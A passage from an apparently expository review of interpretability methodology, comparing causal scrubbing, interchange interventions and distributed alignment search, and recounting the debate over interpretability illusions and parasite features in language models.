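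*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026) has researchers register the cut-off in advance. In its demonstration, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses missed thresholds set beforehand. For the mechanism it studied in depth, 97.8% of the positive predictions on 300 new networks were correct. These were simple recurrent networks, which are much easier to produce by the hundred than language models. Still, the paper reports how many hypotheses failed, which papers based on open-ended exploration rarely do.

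A different proposal would limit which alignment maps researchers may consider. Salhan and Voudouris argue in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, that the search for maps is almost unconstrained, which makes results hard to reproduce and often impossible to refute. They want researchers to take their hypotheses from linguistic rules and search only subspaces consistent with those rules. Researchers would then test whether the proposed feature is necessary and sufficient, and measure how localised it is.

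One of their examples, which they give as Turkish, is a rule that *n* becomes *ŋ*, the "ng" sound in "sing", before a *g*. So *sen + ge* becomes *seŋge*, while *sen + de* keeps its *n*. If a model has learned the rule as a separate internal feature, switching the feature off should produce *senge*, and switching it on before a *d* should produce *seŋde*. This is a good test because few other hypotheses would predict exactly those two errors.

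Linguistics can supply such predictions because linguists worked out the rules without looking at any network. But that independence also means that a language model, like the Othello model, may divide up its task differently from the experts, and a search limited to the experts' categories would miss how it does so.

### Five principles from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues are less concerned with any particular test than with what each kind of result allows a researcher to conclude. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades, and propose five principles:

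1. **Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis.** If a method finds meaningful neurons, the behaviour may still depend on patterns across many neurons, so researchers should check neighbouring levels too.
2. **Separate the information a network represents from the information it uses.** Researchers should remove or change the information and see whether later computations respond.
3. **Separate the fact that a component matters from what it does.** When scientists suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song is disrupted at once. After permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden change had upset other circuits, so its effect did not show what the region itself does.
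4. **Find out how the components depend on one another.** In mice, one brain area on each side holds a plan for the next movement. When scientists briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the animal had to move. Each side could therefore keep the plan and restore it to the other.
5. **Look for what stays the same.** Researchers should repeat the analysis under other conditions, such as different random seeds, and then ask again whether they chose the right unit. In some language models, the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training while the heads that carried it out changed.

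They also say that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. They intend the principles to be applied as a cycle, with no fixed order.

The third principle adds most to the older advice about probes. The same effect may fit several accounts of what a component does, so one successful intervention may not settle the question, although "validate with interventions" can sound as if it does. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit passed the obvious test for carrying the repeated name but mostly carry its position. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the exact operation a component performs, and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. However, they argue from earlier studies and set no thresholds, so their principles help more with wording a claim than with deciding whether the evidence for it is sufficient.

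### Where the hypothesis comes from

The main objection to all this advice is that testing an algorithm doesn't help anyone think of it. Bau's tutorial on probes makes the same point about interventions: "You need to know what to look for". It recommends probes for exploring, but Belinkov's survey notes that someone must also choose a property before using a probe. Probes can therefore help researchers find where a network stores something, but they help much less with discovering what it stores.

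One reply, from Geiger and colleagues in *Causal Abstraction*, is that it is often quite easy to devise simple algorithms for a task. On this view, the hard part is finding out whether a network really uses one of them. This is plausible when the task is comparing a price with two bounds. The Othello case shows the view's limits, because Bau's team did not think of "my stone or your stone" even though the idea is simple and the rules of the game are public. For a task like deciding whether to refuse a request, researchers have no rulebook to start from.

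Another reply is that a failed hypothesis can lead to a better one. When results are noisy, Bau advises looking for a subset of the data on which they are clean, and he says he is "very embarrassed" that his team did not try this. Every other move would have been such a subset. The same player makes all of those moves, so "black" always means "mine" or always means "yours", and a linear probe for colour works. The researcher then only has to find what differs on the remaining moves. Li and colleagues' method of dividing the inputs automates much the same idea, and it can start from a crude hypothesis.

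The most convincing reply is to explore first and test afterwards, as Bau's students do. Causal abstraction has no rule about where a hypothesis comes from, so a researcher can form one after an afternoon of looking at plots and still test it strictly, if the test uses new inputs. Hu and colleagues' cycle allows this too.

Exploration can go on indefinitely without producing anything testable. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team advises researchers to set a time limit for exploring and then validate what they find on a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. The team also recommends trying simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing before inventing new ones.

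The table compares the main advice from each side. Each column combines recommendations from several researchers, who do not agree on everything.

| | Academic NLP advice | Circuits advice |
|---|---|---|
| When to state a hypothesis | Before the test, as an algorithm with an alignment map. Potts wants it before the experiments; Bau lets students explore first. | After exploring, once the researcher knows what evidence would count against it. |
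| What counts as evidence | Interventions that give the predicted output, especially where the output should change. A probe's accuracy is only a lead. | While exploring, anything informative. Later, experiments that separate rival hypotheses. Olah and Jermyn also give weight to detailed visible structure. |
| Which baselines | Control tasks, untrained networks, random rotations and rival algorithms. | Simple methods that people would really use, tuned with equal care, plus shuffled data and random vectors. |
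| What a researcher may claim | From a probe, that information is present. From interventions, that the network follows the algorithm as far as the two agree. | From a striking example, that a pattern exists. From quantitative tests, what a component does, with the limitations stated. |
| What to do after a failure | Try another location or algorithm, or find the inputs on which the hypothesis works. Don't conclude that the structure is absent. | Look for another explanation or change approach. Drop the idea by default after a sprint of one or two weeks. |

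## Do the two sides' formal tests accept the same explanations?

The circuits community's advice relies partly on the researcher's judgement, but it also includes a formal test. Researchers had mostly made up new checks for each paper, so in 2022 Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* set out a general procedure for turning an explanation of a network into an experiment. The procedure resembles the academic side's interchange-intervention test. Its developers knew that work well but forgot to cite it, and they thought their own was importantly different. The two tests overlap a good deal, but each can pass an explanation that the other rejects.

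### How causal scrubbing works

An explanation identifies the information that matters at each point in a network, which implies that any other information there can change without hurting performance. Causal scrubbing tests this by changing as much of that other information as the explanation allows, all at once, and measuring whether the network still performs as well.

Take a simplified version of Redwood's own example. A network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D answers "true" if either check succeeds. A further component, C, also feeds into D but supposedly doesn't matter. The test works like this:

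1. Write the explanation as a graph and match each of its nodes to a part of the network. Researchers may first rewrite the network in any equivalent form, for example by splitting a head's output into the part along one direction and the rest.
2. Split the network's graph into a tree that has a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. If a component affects the output by two routes, each route gets its own copy of that component.
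3. Pick an input, say (5, 6, 7), and work backwards from the output. D should be true here, so choose at random another input on which D should be true, say (8, 0, 4).
4. On (8, 0, 4), A should be true and B false. Compute A from a random input whose first number is above 3, and B from a random input whose second number is 3 or less. Take everything that supposedly doesn't matter, including C, from inputs chosen without restriction.
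5. Let the network finish, and record its loss (a measure of error). Repeat this many times and compare the average with the network's normal average loss.

In this run, D still receives "true" from A and "false" from B, so the network should output "true" even though its activations come from several unrelated inputs. If performance drops, the explanation has left out something the network uses.

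Redwood usually reports the result as a percentage of the loss recovered:

*recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_network)*

*L_random* is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. Scores can go above 100% or below zero.

Causal scrubbing substitutes real activations from other inputs, rather than the averages used in Redwood's IOI study, because the network may never produce the average activation. Choosing real activations at random keeps the component's usual range of behaviour and removes only its connection to the current input.

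### What each test compares

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compare the tests in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*. Both camps had some influence on the paper, since Garriga-Alonso had helped develop causal scrubbing and Geiger gave feedback.

The interchange test intervenes on both the network and the high-level model, and its swaps may change the answer. Causal scrubbing intervenes only on the network, and only with swaps that would leave every value in the high-level model unchanged. In causal scrubbing, the researcher uses the high-level model only to determine which inputs may be swapped.

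Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* that causal scrubbing establishes no correspondence between interventions on the algorithm and interventions on the network. In their framework, a perfect causal scrubbing score means that the network's behaviour survives the replacements, which is a weaker claim than that the network follows the algorithm.

The two tests give different results for an empty explanation, in which every variable in the high-level model just stores all of its inputs. No two different inputs then count as equivalent, so causal scrubbing can't replace anything and the explanation gets a perfect score. The interchange test rejects it because a high-level model that only stores its inputs never produces an answer that could match the network's.

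Causal scrubbing is stricter in one respect because it splits the graph into a tree. Suppose component B affects the output both directly and through component C, which also receives the input directly. An interchange intervention gives B a single value, which is used on both routes. Causal scrubbing makes a copy of B for each route, and it can take the two copies' values from two different inputs and C's direct input from a third. No ordinary intervention on this graph can mix three inputs in the output, so causal scrubbing may expose failures that the interchange test would never trigger. However, its computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. One of Redwood's explanations of a small network combined up to 51 inputs in a single run.

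Jenner and colleagues also compare a third method, Jenner's *locally consistent abstractions*. It uses an explicit translation τ for every variable, normally learned from data, and checks one step of the computation at a time. For each component, translating its inputs and then carrying out the high-level step must give the same result as running the component and then translating its output.

| | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Locally consistent abstractions |
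|---|---|---|---|
| Where the researcher intervenes | Network and high-level model | Network only, where nothing should change | No separate intervention needed |
| What the researcher compares | Final outputs, one swap at a time | Average performance before and after | The result of each step |
| A bad explanation that can pass | One with invented steps that don't affect the output | The same, plus one that keeps all information or whose errors cancel | One that omits a duplicate mechanism |
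| Computing time | Linear for each swap | Up to exponential | Linear, plus learning the translations |

### Invented steps in the middle

Both the interchange test and causal scrubbing check only outputs. Jenner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network whose output never changes. Suppose the network takes in *x*, *y* and *z* and always outputs 0. One location inside it holds *x + y*, and a later location always holds 0.

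A researcher proposes that the first location holds *x + y*, that the second holds *(x + y) × z*, and that the algorithm then outputs 0 whatever the product is. After every interchange intervention, the network and the algorithm both output 0, so the IIA is 1.00. The explanation also passes causal scrubbing, since no replacement can affect the network's performance.

The full commuting condition rejects this explanation because setting the sum to 9 while *z* is 3 makes the algorithm's second variable 27 but leaves the network's second location at 0. The local method also rejects it, because no translation can turn a location that is always 0 into a product that varies.

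An explanation of a useful network, like one of a network that always outputs 0, can contain invented steps as long as they don't affect the output. A perfect IIA score therefore does not establish a full causal abstraction, which also requires the intermediate variables to affect one another as the algorithm predicts. Preferring simpler explanations would remove some invented steps, but Jenner and colleagues don't know whether it would remove them all.

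### Errors that cancel

Another weakness of causal scrubbing is that it compares averages. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested it on small computations whose workings they knew. The method did well on a program that added four digits in a fixed order. They tried all 24 orders as hypotheses, and the loss rose more when a hypothesis got more of the order wrong.

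It failed on a program that was itself inaccurate. The inputs were lists of numbers whose last entry was either +1 or −1, and the task was to add them up. The program always gave an answer that was 2 too high. The false hypothesis was that the last number made no difference, so causal scrubbing replaced it at random:

| Original last number | Replacement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
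| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **2** | **2** |

The false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though the replacement changes the answer half the time. The interchange test would reject the hypothesis, because the program's output is always 1 or 3 more than the sum of the other numbers and so never equals the output of a high-level model that adds only those numbers.

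Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual inputs, which Redwood's researchers told them they had begun to do. Redwood had used averages because an explanation that had to match the network on every input would also have to reproduce random noise, which researchers usually aren't trying to understand. That is a fair defence when the question is why a network performs well overall, but a poor one when the question is what the network computes, since a mechanism that has no net effect on these inputs may matter on others.

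False explanations can even make a network look better than it is. Redwood's researchers imagined a game in which a network has to guess one bit of a scrambled code that it cannot compute:

- In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1.
- In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20.
- "I don't know" always earns 0.

The network guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones. If half the rounds are easy, it averages 0.25 points.

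Now suppose a researcher claims that the network outputs the correct answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing may then replace a hard input with an easy one on which the network guesses that answer. It does so in half of the hard rounds, and the overall average rises to about 2.6 points.

Redwood's researchers suspected that no efficient test could catch every false explanation. They proposed letting an adversary add details to an explanation to see whether the score changes. In the game, the adversary would add that the type of round matters, and the average would drop back to 0.25. But the researchers had not worked out how to combine two explanations that divide the network in incompatible ways.

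### Which results imply which

Jenner and colleagues found that any full causal abstraction also passes the interchange test and is locally consistent. They say there are probably no other cases where passing one test guarantees passing another, though they had not written down a counterexample for every pair. Even a full causal abstraction may fail causal scrubbing, because causal scrubbing's tree creates combinations of activations that the other tests never produce.

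The local method disagrees with the output-based tests in both directions. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and averages their results, an explanation that mentions only one copy will often pass the local method and fail the output-based tests. The local method is also less sensitive to small errors that grow. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the explanation is the same simulation with slightly less precise numbers. Each step is almost right, so the local method finds only a small error. After enough steps, the final positions are completely different, and both output-based tests reject the explanation.

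Early interchange tests had another gap because researchers swapped only one variable at a time. If a network takes a majority vote among five identical components, changing one of them never changes the result. So a researcher could give some components false roles and still get a perfect score. Current versions swap several variables at once and reject such explanations.

Jenner and colleagues expected the methods to agree in most practical cases. One could require an explanation to pass all of them, but Jenner doubted that stricter tests are always better. Explanations must be larger to pass stricter tests, and he did not know how much passing them improves an explanation's reliability on new kinds of input.

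### Redwood's scores for its own explanations

Redwood first applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers had already worked out an explanation by other means and divided it into three claims. The first claim was about which three heads pass information to the output and what each one checks. The second and third were about where those heads get their information. The first and second claims together recovered 88% of the loss, the first and third recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. The percentage falls as the explanation gets more specific, because a more specific explanation allows more replacements.

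The 72% score corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of only 0.57, or a score of about 87% on Redwood's scale. The scale is generous because its zero point is a very confident network with shuffled answers, which does far worse than an uninformed guess. The researchers still thought their explanation meaningful, because the network is so confident that every mistake scrubbing causes adds a lot to the loss.

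They also tested the usual account of induction heads, the heads that continue a repeated "Aunt Sally". On this account, their queries and values come directly from the tokens, and their keys come from the head that records the preceding token. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the researchers tested this in a two-layer model without MLPs. They set the zero point at the loss when the induction heads process unrelated text. Separately, the claims about values, keys and queries recovered 90%, 79% and 51%. Together they recovered only 35%, so the researchers revised the explanation:

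| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The usual account | 35% |
| Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 91% |
| Instead, for queries, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 86% |

They preferred the final version to the one that scored 91% because it makes more specific claims about what the heads do. When researchers who had written about induction heads heard about the experiment, their guesses were close to the 35% figure, so specialists already knew that the usual account was incomplete. Causal scrubbing measured how incomplete it was and helped to show where the missing information came from.

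### Later use

A few months after publication, one of the developers wrote in a comment that they most regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. They would have taken a score of 95% as a sign that an explanation was basically right. With lower scores, they could not tell whether an explanation had missed a few minor factors or was too incomplete to be useful. They wanted to judge explanations by whether they helped with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

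Buck Shlegeris, another of the developers, said he regretted calling causal scrubbing a test of hypotheses. He came to see it as a way to derive one very demanding prediction from a hypothesis, and a false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction. He was less sympathetic to the objection that the method is too strict for circuits. If a hypothesis implies that certain swaps are harmless and they do harm, he could not see how the hypothesis could be true.

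In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But he said the project's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led his team to abandon the field within months. The method gained little following, which he attributed to its being annoying to implement and making people's explanations look bad. He had also come to believe that faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models were infeasible. A reply to his review named several successful uses, all on toy or very small models, including one in which the explanation of modular addition held up quite well.

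Surveys still present causal scrubbing as a standard method. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka described it in 2025 as a kind of ablation study, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues listed it and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit. Its practice of replacing activations with those from other inputs instead of with averages has clearly lasted. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made this practice common.

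There is less evidence that researchers run the full causal scrubbing procedure. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers whose weights are mostly zero so that their circuits would be easier to read. They drew on causal scrubbing but replaced everything outside a circuit with averages, and they acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards.

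They also made the kind of practical check that Redwood's researchers had come to favour. One of their circuits determines whether to close a nested list in Python code by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, longer lists should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did make such mistakes, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

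## What was the dispute over interpretability illusions about?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tunes directions until the patches succeed, so a success may come from the search and not from anything the network normally does. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that this happens in practice. They said a patch can make a model behave as if a feature had changed by opening a pathway the model does not normally use, and they called the result an interpretability illusion. Two months later, the researchers who had developed DAS published a reply rejecting the label. It was the most direct exchange between the two communities, although one researcher ended up as an author on both sides.

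### A pathway the network does not use

A patch along a direction can change the output only if two things are true. The two inputs must have different values along the direction, and later parts of the network must respond to it. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated sources:

- A *disconnected* direction has no effect on the output, whatever its value. Its value may still differ from input to input.
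- A *dormant* direction could affect the output, but its value hardly varies on normal inputs, so patching it alone does almost nothing.

Their toy network takes a number *x* and outputs the same number. It has three hidden units with input weights 1, 0 and 1 and output weights 0, 2 and 1. The units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), so the output is 0 × *x* + 2 × 0 + 1 × *x* = *x*. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit also holds *x*, but it is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant because its value is always 0.

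Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the diagonal between the first two units, *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The hidden units hold (1, 0, 1) on the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on the input 5.
2. The components along *v* are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so they differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding this difference along *v* raises each of the first two units by 2, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

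Patching the third unit would also give 5, but the diagonal patch does not change that unit. Fully patching the first unit, the second unit or both leaves the output at 1. Only patching along the diagonal uses the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one.

MLP layers have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, a layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect the layer's output. These dimensions, the *null space* of the output weights, can still hold information that the layer has read in. The layer could also write in almost any direction of the residual stream, including directions it doesn't normally write to. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect most MLP layers between two communicating parts of a circuit to contain illusory directions, even if the layer itself plays no role.

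### The IOI experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the IOI task, where GPT-2 Small's S-inhibition heads pass the position of the repeated name to the name mover heads. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a single direction that carries the position, once in this MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch should make the model answer with the repeated name.

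Their main measure was the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD). If *D* is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, then

*FLDD = 1 − D(after the patch) / D(before the patch)*

A value of 0% means no change, and 100% means the patch removed the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100%, the model tends to prefer the repeated name, and below 0%, the patch has strengthened the preference for the correct one. They also counted how many predictions flipped. The test sentences used names, places and a template that were not used in the search.

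| What the researchers patched | FLDD | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part in the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

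The paper's conference version has the same figures, but its table caption reverses the first measure, so that 100% means no change. The definition in that version's text and the caption in the full paper both match the formula above.

Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the entire layer slightly strengthened it. Removing the direction's null-space part also eliminated most of its effect, as expected if the effect was an illusion.

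The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, kept most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the name movers cannot read. It was also close to the direction that they had calculated, without DAS, would most shift the name movers' attention (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). The model therefore probably uses the residual stream direction, but not the other one that DAS found.

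### Two mechanisms that cancel?

The whole-layer result alone does not prove that the MLP is uninvolved. In the toy network, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1, 0)/√2, changes the output from 1 to −3. One diagonal adds 4 and the other subtracts 4, so one could say that the first two units contain two real mechanisms that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and also show that rotating the toy network's axes makes the "illusory" direction look like the faithful one.

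They had more evidence for GPT-2. They generated an MLP with random weights, used DAS to find a direction in its activations, and patched along that direction. They then added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This had an even stronger effect than patching the direction found in the trained layer. This is the best evidence in the paper, because it suggests that such a direction exists whatever the layer has learned. They also thought it unlikely that many layers contain strong mechanisms that cancel almost exactly.

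Their argument still assumes that MLP layers and attention heads are meaningful units. They concede that the word "illusory" would be much harder to defend if researchers could freely mix activations from different components.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions will be common. They regard these directions as an ordinary part of how networks represent information and think interpretability methods should be able to find them.

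Wu and colleagues first apply the test that removes the null-space part of a direction to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides accept as faithful. The output depends only on how far the hidden activation extends along (0, 2, 1). The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. When they patch from 5 into 1 along the first part alone, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so they say that even this accepted direction is an illusion by this test.

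However, the figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. When both vectors are rescaled to length 1, the patch gives 5 for this direction and 5 for the illusory diagonal, which gave 2.6 before rescaling. Rescaling therefore removes the apparent illusion, although a footnote in the reply says it would make the illusion larger. The problem with the test is that it fails to distinguish the two directions, not that it wrongly rejects the third unit.

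The test does work if the first two units are treated as a separate component, as the MLP is in GPT-2. Removing the disconnected unit from the diagonal then leaves only the dormant unit, and patching that unit has no effect. Wu and colleagues are right that a faithful direction can lie partly in the null space, because inputs naturally vary there too. Their point weakens one of the arguments about GPT-2, but the whole-layer patch and the random-weights experiment do not depend on that argument.

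Their second objection is that flipping 4.2% of predictions means the search found nothing. GPT-2 gets about 92% of the task right, and in their own study of Alpaca they routinely saw an IIA of around 85%. They repeated the IOI search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. Anyone who judged DAS by IIA would have accepted the residual stream direction and rejected the MLP one, so the objection is a good defence of how the developers of DAS use it.

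Their third objection is that FLDD can change while behaviour stays the same. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 and raises the other name's to 0.4975, FLDD is about 50% even though the model's answer has hardly changed. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2 favours the correct name far more strongly than in this example. Its average logit difference in the conference version is about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the correct name. A 46.7% decrease in the logit difference would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1.

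Makelov and colleagues had already defended FLDD in the full paper, arguing that three components with effects of this size could together change an answer that none could change alone. The reply's own results support this argument. When Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head had an IIA of about zero, including the two that earlier work had identified as carrying the position signal. A very low IIA therefore can't show that a component plays no part. FLDD is better at detecting partial contributions, but it also gives more weight to partial effects that come from an unused pathway.

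### Changing one fact at a time

The second experiment by Makelov and colleagues does not have the low-accuracy problem. They ran DAS separately on each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. By patching a single direction in an MLP layer, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part of the direction, and patching the whole layer hardly affected the model's choice between Paris and Rome.

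Wu and colleagues object that the experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair. A direction found this way supports only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer" and would probably fail on other facts. This is a strong objection to treating the experiment as a failure of DAS.

It matters less for another conclusion that Makelov and colleagues drew. They showed that each such patch corresponds to a small edit of the layer's weights with nearly the same effect. This could explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. The illusion here is assuming that a successful edit reveals where the model stores a fact, which is a mistake whether or not the edit works for other facts.

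The exchange left open whether DAS can produce a high IIA on new inputs through a pathway that the model does not use. The IOI direction rarely flipped the answer on new sentences, and the fact directions flipped answers only on the pairs used to find them.

### An author on both sides

The 2023 paper thanks Atticus Geiger for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". He then became an author of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the version for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. He is also the second author of the reply, which thanks Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on a draft.

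In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues keep the word "illusion" but add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. They recommend running methods such as DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and looking for evidence beyond the model's final output. For the IOI direction in the residual stream, they checked which components write to it and found that only the S-inhibition heads distinguished the two name orders along it. They also examined how the direction behaves on ordinary web text.

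Some later researchers followed this advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches in the residual stream and inspects the resulting subspaces by hand. Its method also chooses subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, instead of those with the largest patching effect. An illusory direction and the directions around it depend strongly on each other, so the method should avoid illusory directions.

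### High scores from unrelated directions

In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Texas at Austin addressed much of what the exchange had left open. Their paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026), describes a broader problem that includes the original illusion as a special case. Suppose one direction separates the inputs by some property and another steers the output, but the model does not connect the two. A search can link them and make it look as if the property controls the output. The first direction doesn't have to lie in the null space, because the model may use it for something else.

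Their first example tests the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, so that "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". No competent English model follows this rule. Yet in Pythia-1B, a small open model, Sutter and colleagues found an alignment that let them control the verb's number by patching the subject's gender, and it worked on held-out sentences.

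The second example tests a hypothesis that has been seriously proposed, that Llama-3.1-8B stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If so, patching the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found an alignment that produced such changes. But when they removed the two dimensions it used, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions had about as little effect. This is strong evidence that the model does not need the feature, but it is not proof, because they note that backup components might have hidden some of the damage.

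Both alignments used slightly more flexible maps than standard DAS, which allows only rotations. With a rotation, a patch must read the difference between two inputs and write the change along the same direction. The more flexible maps add a small linear transformation, which lets the patch read along one direction and write along another. Rotations were less effective on the verb task and could not capture the carry. Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations can produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions. The experiments therefore give clear reason for caution about flexible maps, and less reason for caution about standard DAS.

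They also reply to the point about the null space, arguing that a feature is unfaithful if it combines two causally unrelated directions, whether or not either lies in the null space. This criterion is better than the original but harder to apply, because they have no general definition of "causally unrelated" and rely on signs such as the independence of gender and number in English grammar.

They compare their result with *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), which divides departures from a model's normal activations into harmless ones and "pernicious" ones that can activate hidden pathways. Parasite features belong to the second kind but can be harder to notice, because the patched activation may be one the model normally reaches on other inputs.

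### How the training objective inflates effects

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), from the same month, examines why a search would favour such directions. It compares each learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. The whole-activation patch involves no training, so it cannot have created a pathway. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, patches learned with DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-activation patches.

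Their explanation starts by dividing an activation into perpendicular directions. The effects of patching each direction add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole activation. In the toy network the sum is exact. The two diagonals contribute +4 and −4, the third unit contributes +4, and patching all three units changes the output by 4. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the remaining directions has the opposite sign.

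Standard DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it tends to select such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz derive the original illusion as the extreme case, in which patching the whole activation has no effect but patching along a diagonal direction does. They also argue that the opposing effect is not evidence of a second mechanism, because the other directions only undo a movement that the first patch introduced. This favours Makelov and colleagues' view over the view that two real mechanisms cancel.

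They tested the explanation on 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They trained DAS at the last activation before the output, either with its usual objective or to match the effect of changing the input. The second objective removed most of the excess. Wu and colleagues had blamed the illusions on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Training seems to be the main cause, but the problem also occurs with the cross-entropy objective that the developers of DAS normally use.

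These results also weaken the advice to search in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz worked there throughout, and DAS still exceeded the whole-activation patch at most sites inside the networks, including some where that patch had no significant effect. Sutter and colleagues also found their parasite features in the residual stream. Even the accepted IOI direction scores 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream and 111.5% for the direction calculated from the name movers' attention without DAS. The other evidence for the accepted direction is unaffected, but part of that direction's score probably comes from the DAS search.

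Comparing a learned patch with a patch of the whole activation takes little compute and would have exposed the MLP direction immediately. The comparison is less useful when two inputs differ in more than the variable under test. In the addition example, patching the whole activation from 18 + 11 would push the model towards 29, whereas the carry hypothesis predicts 81. A researcher then needs other evidence, such as what happens to the model's sums when the proposed feature is removed.

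## Can either method single out one correct explanation?

Even if a researcher avoids every known illusion, several incompatible explanations of one network may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They tested both orders of work, which they named where-then-what and what-then-where. They call two explanations incompatible if both describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

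### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, so Méloux and colleagues used a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. They then made four searches, the first two for where-then-what and the last two for what-then-where:

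1. **Circuits.** List the possible sub-networks, delete everything outside each one, and keep those that still get every answer right.
2. **Interpretations.** Go through each of these circuits layer by layer, and list the logic gates (such as AND and OR) that fit each neuron's activations.
3. **Algorithms.** Write down formulas that compute XOR. There are 56 up to a certain depth, but for this example the researchers tried only two.
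4. **Alignments.** Try every group of neurons as the location of each intermediate value, and keep the alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

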